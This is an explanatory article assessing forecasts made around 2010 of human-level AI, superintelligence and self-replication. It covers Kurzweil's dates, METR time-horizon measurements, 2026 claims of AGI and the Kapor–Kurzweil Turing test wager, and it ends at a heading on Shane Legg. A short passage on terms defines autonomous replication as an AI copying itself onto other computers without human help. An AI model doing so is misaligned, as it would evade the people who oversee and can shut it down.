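# How predictions of machine superintelligence and self-replication made around 2010 have fared

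## What was forecast around 2010, and how to judge it now

Between about 2005 and 2013, a few futurists, AI researchers and philosophers put dates or probabilities on the arrival of machines as intelligent as people, machines far more intelligent than people, and machines that copy themselves. Their forecasts appeared in popular books, blog posts, conference questionnaires and a few academic papers, and most people working in AI at the time took little notice. Some of the dates have passed, but the best known (2028, 2029 and 2045) have not. Several technology executives nevertheless said in autumn 2026 that the forecast machines were already here.

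### AI in 2010

The leading AI systems of 2010 each did one job. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but the best programs for the board game Go still needed a large head start to beat a professional. In the first ImageNet contest, held in 2010, programs had five guesses to label each photograph, and the winner failed on about 28% of the photographs. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* early in 2011, after a team had spent years building it for that game. Google disclosed in October 2010 that it was testing self-driving cars on public roads in California, with a person at the wheel. No program could write a usable page of prose on request or turn a plain-English description into a substantial piece of working software.

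Very few researchers worked on general intelligence, meaning a single system able to take on any mental task. Those who did held the first of their regular conferences in Memphis in 2008, and DeepMind, a start-up whose stated aim was general intelligence, opened in London in 2010. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, he found, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because many had watched the early promises fail. He knew of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005.

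That left a small circle of people making forecasts with dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published his in *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 bestseller. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted his on a personal blog. Attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence filled in questionnaires, and a blogger named Alexander Kruel wrote to AI researchers in 2011 and 2012 and published their answers online. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one large collection of individual AI forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. People who read each other's books and attend each other's conferences do not form their opinions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

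### The terms

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means nearly the same thing, but people who use the term have never agreed on the details. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Jack Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Meeting that definition depends on the labour market as much as on mental ability, so an AI system could match a good mathematician or lawyer for years before it qualified.

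Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The usual argument for expecting it soon after human-level AI comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The argument gives no date and no estimate of how long each round would take, so forecasters have had to get both from elsewhere.

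"Singularity" is a looser term. It usually means a period when greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change so fast that people can't foresee what follows. Kurzweil uses it for the merging of humans with machines, which he expects by 2045. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, lists several other meanings, including technological growth that escapes human control. He complains that the executives who say the singularity has come never say which meaning they intend.

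Self-replication has two meanings, which involve very different engineering problems. Physical self-replication, the kind forecasters around 2010 mostly had in mind, is a machine building a working copy of itself from supplied materials. Building the copy is difficult because the machine has to make its own motors, bearings and circuits or have someone supply them. Autonomous replication is an AI system setting up running copies of itself on other computers without a person doing it. Any computer can copy a file in seconds, so the hard part is getting access to other computers and keeping the copies running there.

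### How to mark a forecast

A forecaster who names only a year is wrong if the year ends without the event. Muehlhauser records that in 1962 Good guessed the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and that by 1970 his central date was sixteen years later, with an ultraintelligent machine expected in about 1994, give or take ten years. Both forecasts failed, the second even at its outer limit of 2004.

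Bets are the easiest forecasts to judge, because two people have to settle them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) mentions a bet he made in 2010 with a friend, Ryan Avent, about the future of autonomous vehicles. Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026.

Most of the careful forecasters around 2010 instead gave the years by which they thought the event 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened. An invented example shows how to judge such a forecast. Suppose that at the end of 2010 Anna gives human-level AI a 10% chance by the end of 2016, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2076. If 2016 ends without human-level AI, that does not refute Anna, who thought that outcome 90% likely. If she spreads her probability evenly between her dates, she gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, which leaves a 70% chance that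 it will not have arrived by then.

Suppose Boris gives only a 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2042, which on the same even spread comes to 5% by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by then, Boris has done slightly better than Anna. He gave the actual outcome a 95% chance, compared with her 70%, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. On this evidence alone, someone who trusted the two equally in 2010 should now lean towards Boris by about 58 to 42.

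Forecasters often use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On the question "by the end of 2026?" Anna's penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and Boris's is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. Someone who had been certain that human-level AI would come by 2020 would get the maximum penalty of 1. The score therefore penalizes misplaced certainty heavily and Anna's forecast fairly lightly. It works best over many separate questions, but the forecasts of human-level AI all concern the same event, and one outcome is not enough to tell whether a forecaster has good judgement or got lucky.

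If Anna had learned nothing about AI since 2010 except that it had not yet reached human level, she would have to drop the 30% she had placed on the years now past and scale the remaining 70% up to 100%. That would move her 50% date from 2036 to 2051. She can keep 2036 as her 50% date only if something that has happened since 2010 makes human-level AI look closer than she had reason to think then.

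An open forecast, one whose date has not come, can still be examined even though nobody can yet mark it right or wrong. A reader can check whether the milestones the forecaster expected along the way have appeared in roughly the expected order, whether the reasoning held or progress came by a quite different route, and how much probability the forecaster gave to a world like the present one. Someone who predicted in 2010 that detailed brain scans would lead to human-level AI in 2030 would deserve less credit than the date suggests if it arrived that year from programs trained on text. In every case, the fair definition of a term such as "human-level AI" is the forecaster's own, because a reader who substitutes a looser or stricter one can make almost any forecast look right or wrong.

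### The yardstick at the end of 2026

To say whether the present looks like the world that a forecaster expected, one needs some measure of what AI can now do. The one that forecasters quote most is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time that humans typically take over tasks which an AI system completes with 50% success. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and times them, then runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each. It fits a curve to the results:

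P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's table of January 2026. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, from the spring of 2025, at around 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is an increase by a factor of about 270, or eight doublings in three years, which is one about every four and a half months.

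That number should be read with caution. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its tasks are long enough. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, and someone who knew the project would often have been faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model completes every two-hour task half the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the task set, and GPT-5's was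 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger set that METR adopted in January 2026.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall within that range, so those early gains were less of an achievement than they look on the chart, but the later doublings are not affected.

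On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found the exponential trend continuing for some abilities. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

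AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in their own work, where tasks aren't tidied up beforehand. In its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out a job step by step on a computer) succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. Success varied widely with the type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses a stricter standard of 80% success instead of 50%, and calculates that AI meets it on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. The 16-minute figure includes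 his own upward correction for impossible tasks and broken tools. Anthropic has released less, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The famous charts seem to cover only tidy technical tasks with a checkable answer. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but it seems more accurate to say that they are narrower than many of their readers suppose. Progress on such tasks has been enormous since 2023. AI systems are much weaker at the untidy work of a research company, but they are improving there too, with a success rate that doubled between March and October.

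Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare models, have been losing their usefulness within months. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected set of 43 problems. Another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests players on unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the launch in March 2026 scored about 0.5%. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that six months later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with other models,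 and it is well below the maximum. Astra scored lower still on some other tests, including 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

### Whether anything yet counts as AGI

Astra's release in early September started the current argument about whether AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that it had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, had warned against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

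The case for the claim rests on one model's ability to do respectable work in mathematics, programming, science and office tasks, and on some startling results. The most impressive so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had written the 17-million-line proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent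 checkers had accepted the proof.

That settles whether the proof is correct. It is harder to say how much of it is Claude's work, because the evidence is mainly Alpöge's word. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was publishing before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. If that is accurate, an AI system did much of the decisive work on a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. His account calls for some caution because he works for the company that sells Claude, but a mathematician gains little by giving away the credit for such a proof.

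Elon Musk responded on 22 November that superintelligence was here and welcomed his readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he did not say which system he meant and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, and no robot close to an eight-year-old's abilities. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the obvious retort that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples count against Musk's claim, but they mostly concern acting in the physical world, and a system could in principle do all of a person's mental work and still be unable to clear a table. Carl Franzen raises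 a more relevant objection in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), that people still choose the problems, supply the first ideas for solving them and have to interpret the results.

Marcus makes the fullest case against. He wrote it in the summer of 2026, before Astra, when Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were already talking of a singularity. He judges AI by ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and by Marcus's count AI at the time could manage two at most. He adds that large employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again, and that people could still switch the systems off if they chose to. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that machines have advanced far along some but not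 others. He doubts that later generations will ever call one moment the singularity, and he thinks superintelligence is unlikely this decade.

His count is now out of date. The events of November are directly relevant to one of the bet's tasks, turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. His standard is also very high. He asks for AI "as good or better than the best human", and hardly any human could complete a list that also includes Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries. Failing such a test is good evidence that an AI is not superintelligent, but weaker evidence that it is below human level. Huang and Brockman did not state their standard, so nobody can check whether Astra met it.

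The ordinary meaning of human-level AI lies between the two. It is roughly the full range of mental work that a person can do, and by that definition the results on judgement matter more than the Riemann proof or the missing robots. Agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, so they do not yet cover that range. The gap may close quickly, though not every release narrows it. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi thought that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model at the start of December, was more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Forecasts of human-level AI by 2020 or 2025 were therefore wrong on any ordinary definition. Forecasts of 2028 or 2029 could still prove right, and are far more likely to than most AI researchers would have thought in 2010.

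## Ray Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil was a successful inventor long before he was known as a forecaster. He built the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, turned it into a reading machine for the blind, and later sold speech-recognition systems. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that he began tracking technical trends to time his own products, since most inventions fail by coming too early or too late. By 2005, when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, he had developed this work into a theory of history. He predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with people and a machine and tries to tell which is the machine. Kurzweil treats passing it as the mark of human-level AI.

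### The argument of *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil bases the theory on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He holds that the basic measures of information technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, follow regular exponential curves that wars and recessions do not affect. In his account, any single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, and the pressure to keep improving leads engineers to the next one. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking in the 1950s, and transistors replaced them, followed by integrated circuits. He counts integrated circuits, whose number of components per chip doubles regularly under Moore's law, as the fifth technology to continue the curve.

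He also expects the growth rate to rise, because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next and a growing industry attracts more investment. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals, but Kurzweil claims that growth in computing is "doubly exponential", meaning that the intervals shrink. He wrote in 2001 that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was by then doubling every year.

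Kurzweil next estimated how much computing the brain does. One estimate he used came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reckoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this processing, so Moravec scaled his figure up to roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil's other estimates were between 10^14 and 10^15. He settled on 10^16 to be conservative, with 10^13 bits of memory. He wrote that a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy it by around 2020.

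Kurzweil thought machines would need the right software as well as fast hardware. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region works and writing programs that do the same. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, as was the size of scan databases, and that working models were following close behind. He predicted that in the 2020s tiny robots in the bloodstream would scan the brain from inside. Researchers would have an effective model of human intelligence by the middle of that decade, and a machine that could pass for human by its end.

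AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) sets out the further calculation behind the date of 2045, with page references. Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. At that price, a year's spending would buy 10^26 calculations per second of new capacity, which is also his figure for all living human brains together (10^10 people at 10^16 each). By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil chose the later date because he thought the changes to human life in the early 2030s would not yet be deep enough to count as a singularity.

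As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil's argument doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion rather than one or a thousand. A billion may work as an upper limit, by which something drastic should have happened, but it can't identify a particular year. The calculation also compares all living brains with only the machines built in one year, when it should count all the machines in use, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. A bigger problem is that Kurzweil never measures software progress on the same scale as hardware progress, so nothing guarantees that the necessary software and hardware will arrive together.

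His own figures also contain an odd jump. In them, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows only tenfold between about 2020 and the early 2030s, then a billionfold in the next dozen years or so. Even a steadily shrinking doubling time does not easily produce such a sudden change.

### What $1,000 buys

The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted arrived almost on schedule, when Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second in November 2011 with the high-precision numbers that scientists use. His forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy has been much less accurate.

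*Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, checks a similar forecast from Kurzweil's 1999 book, that a computer costing $6,000 (the blogger's figure) would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2019. An Apple desktop computer costing more than $10,000 performed 11 trillion, which the blogger describes as about 1,000 times too few. That comparison is unfair to Kurzweil because graphics cards, which AI programs run on, do far more arithmetic per dollar than desktop processors.

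A better test is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999. Its speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. A 32-bit number can take about four billion different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, still work well with less precise numbers, so chip makers have added circuits that trade precision for speed. Nvidia's peak figures for the card, rounded, compare with Kurzweil's 10^16 as follows.

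| Precision | Calculations per second | Times too slow |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.9 trillion | 11,000 |
| 32-bit | 56 trillion | 180 |
| 16-bit | 225 trillion | 44 |
| 8-bit | 450 trillion | 22 |
| 4-bit | 900 trillion | 11 |

Kurzweil counted "calculations" without specifying a precision, so he could use the figure in the last row. Nvidia advertises twice that speed when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Adjusting for inflation also helps his forecast, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth about $1,650 in 2025. Even with both allowances, the card is more than three times too slow five years after the forecast date, and its price doesn't include the rest of the computer. Its memory holds about 1% of the 10^13 bits that he thought a brain needed.

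Kurzweil's prediction would look better if he had not rounded up his estimate of the brain's computing speed. The card beats Moravec's estimate of 10^14 at 16-bit precision and comes close to 10^15 at 4-bit. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the chip, and nobody can confidently rule out that $1,000 already buys enough raw speed to run a mind.

The growth rate is a cleaner test of the law because it does not depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. In November 2010 Nvidia's GTX 580 cost $499 and did 1.6 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. At the same precision, the 2025 card does about 18 times as many calculations per second per dollar, which is one doubling every 3.4 years. Using the newer card's 4-bit speed raises the gain to about 280-fold, or one doubling every 21 months. Lower precision accounts for about half of those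 doublings, and it can add little more because 4 bits can only be halved twice. Two cards give only a rough measure, but both doubling times are well above the one year that Kurzweil reported in 2001, and he expected the time to keep shrinking. Computing kept getting cheaper at an exponential rate, but without the acceleration on which his later dates depend.

The $1,000 benchmark also leaves out training, which has turned out to be most of the cost of AI. Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, not to create one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4. A machine doing 10^16 calculations per second would need more than 60 years to do that many. Kurzweil could leave training out because he expected to copy the design from the brain.

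That copying is the part of the argument that failed most plainly. The mid-2020s have passed, nobody has used brain scans to build a working model of human intelligence, and no robots scan brains from inside. The neuroscientist David Linden had objected early on that Kurzweil confused data with insight. He thought data about the brain might grow exponentially while understanding grew only steadily, as had happened in genetics after sequencing became cheap. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related objection in 2011. Both were right about neuroscience, but AI developers got around the obstacle by training large neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil deserves credit for insisting that cheap computing would drive progress in AI, which many researchers in 2005 would have disputed. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will also have been right about the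 date, though wrong about where the software would come from.

### Grading his earlier predictions

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to believe the later dates. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the predictions for the first two years can now be checked. In 2010 he counted 147 predictions that he had made for 2009. He judged 115 of them entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He rated another 17 partly correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers quote.

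John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, had seen only an earlier tally, in which Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as successes. In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Rennie complains that the predictions are worded loosely enough to fit whatever happened. For example, Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothing. Rennie replies that if Kurzweil meant smartphones and other small devices, many people in the audience already had one in their pocket, and that anything beyond that did not happen.

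Kurzweil's defence of particular items supports the complaint. He marks his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carry phones in shirt pockets and clip music players to their blouses. He defends his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting cameras and MP3 players as computers. He also stood by the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, although Rennie cites a market survey projecting that they would reach only about 6% of the chip market outside memory by 2015. But Kurzweil fairly objects that picking seven failures out of 108 predictions doesn't show how often he is wrong.

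Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had other people mark all of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He describes the method in a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. He split the text into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online, nine of whom finished some of the work, making 531 assessments. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Armstrong allowed the predictions two extra years to come true, to the end of 2011, and told the volunteers to judge conditions in the United States. They were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt and interpret them as a reader in 1999 would have. Volunteers on Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works, marked the same list separately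 with slightly fewer instructions.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and 34 assessors made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Judge | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
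|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap for 2009 comes from how each side divided the text into statements. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted that as two statements. One of the assessors, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first false and the second true, though only trivially so. On those marks, splitting the sentence helped Kurzweil, although splitting hurts him when several statements depend on one that failed. But this can't explain most of the gap. If Kurzweil had been right about his 127 successes and all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements had been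 false, he would still have scored 74%.

Timing does not explain the difference in marks either, since Armstrong allowed Kurzweil's predictions two extra years to come true. The difference comes mostly from how Kurzweil and the volunteers interpreted ordinary words. When Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, he argued that he had never said they would be common, so it was enough that some military units used them and a few companies sold them. Armstrong's volunteers judged the prediction by what it would have led a reader to expect. Kurzweil may also know of products unknown to the volunteers, which would make some of their marks too harsh. However, he has a reputation to protect, and the volunteers' reading is closer to how people use a forecast. For example, a business that planned to talk to customers through translating telephones in 2009 would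 have lost money, even though the first apps appeared that year.

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions are hard to blame on wording. He predicted that cheaper computing would bring continued economic expansion, but 2009 fell in the worst recession since the 1930s. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong, and The New Atlantis singles out the economic one in its report on his review.

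None of these percentages measures skill on its own. A forecaster can raise the score with safe statements, and the 2019 prediction that assessors rated most highly was that there would still be a human underclass. Many of the predictions are also likely to be right or wrong together, because they all assume that computers will get smaller and cheaper. In 2013 Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used the book as one of five case studies.

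The pattern of errors is more useful for judging 2029 than the totals. The 2019 assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they judged false. These concerned virtual reality and three-dimensional images that would pass for physical presence. Another reader of Armstrong's 2013 post thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and everyday machine translation did arrive, though late, and he had expected neural nets to be in wide use by 2019 when few others did. This record on software is mildly encouraging for a forecast about AI. The drop in accuracy from 42% to 24% as the interval grew from ten years to twenty is less encouraging, even allowing for different assessors, because 2029 was 24 years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near* and 2045 was 40.

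### The wager on the Turing test

One of Kurzweil's forecasts is the subject of a bet with defined terms. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation project for long-term wagers, lists it as *Bet 1*. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that a machine without human experiences and emotions could not keep passing as human under questioning.

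Alan Turing left most of the details open when he proposed the test in 1950. His standard was whether questioners would go wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that fooling 30% of judges for five minutes, which people often take to be the pass mark, comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on a test much more demanding than a five-minute conversation. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may invent life stories. The judges must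 be humans whose intelligence is not enhanced by machines, including computers outside the body, which seems to rule out software for spotting AI-written text.

The computer must then pass two tests. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. Even a machine that judges could not tell from a person could fail the second test by chance, because it would finish in the top half of the four only about half the time, or somewhat more often since ties count in its favour. The general rules do not specify how the results of several trials combine.

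The first widely reported claim of passing the Turing test came in June 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil talked to the program and was unimpressed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he did not claim to have won the bet, and he expected a long run of dubious announcements before a real success.

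Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released much better evidence in March 2025, and the journal version appeared in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In the 2025 version, 284 people played about 1,000 games. In each, a questioner exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When the experimenters told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person steeped in internet culture, questioners took it for the human in 73% of games, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, was taken for the human in 56%. Without the persona, the figure for GPT-4.5 was only 36%.

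In the journal version, Jones and Bergen report that three systems had pass rates of at least 50%, and conclude that AI can imitate people in "short interactions". Another team has since reported a pass in Finnish, though *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) cautions that a model may pass in one social setting but not in others.

These results show that machines can hold a convincing short conversation, but they do not settle the wager, and not only because it requires an official session. The questioners were students and paid online volunteers, many of whom made small talk. The wager's judges will have two hours with each candidate, with time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, and they will probably know something about how language models go wrong. If each judge independently had a 73% chance of being fooled, the computer would fool at least two of the three about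 82% of the time. If two hours of questioning cut each judge's chance of being fooled to 30%, the computer would succeed only about 22% of the time. Five-minute games do not show which chance is nearer the truth.

Still, Kurzweil looks more likely to win the bet than he did in 2002. Any developer could train a model specifically to pass the test, and he has until the end of 2029. He can request an earlier session if he raises the money, though the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one.

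Passing the test might not prove human-level intelligence, although the rules treat it as proof. In the 2025 study, ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed for human in 23% of games, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o without a persona. To imitate a person, a modern model also has to hide how much it knows and how fast it writes. A system could do all the work that people do and still lose the bet for Kurzweil because it sounded too much like a machine. It could also win while failing at much of that work, the way OpenAI's agents failed at it in 2026.

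### Where the dates stand

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024. That month he told the *Observer* that he had been consistent and that 2029 now looked conservative. He said AI would match the most skilled people in most respects by 2029, but might still trail the best humans for a few years after that at things like writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep philosophical ideas. This caveat makes the prediction harder to assess, because if AI is ahead in mathematics and behind in judgement at the end of 2029, he can say he allowed for it. The fairer standard is the one in his 2005 book, a machine whose intelligence cannot be distinguished from a person's, and the wager comes closest to applying it neutrally.

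The 2045 forecast could fail even if the 2029 one comes true. For $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by 2045, starting from the 2025 graphics card at its fastest setting, computing per dollar would have to double every six or seven months for twenty years. The generous count above gives one doubling every 21 months. Superintelligent machines might speed this up, but the forecast would then rest on an intelligence explosion rather than on the long, smooth curves that Kurzweil offered as evidence. An earlier check comes in the early 2030s, when he expected each year's new computers to match the capacity of all living human brains. At the 2025 card's 4-bit speed, the $1 trillion of annual spending he assumed would buy about one-hundredth of that capacity.

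## Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI by 2028

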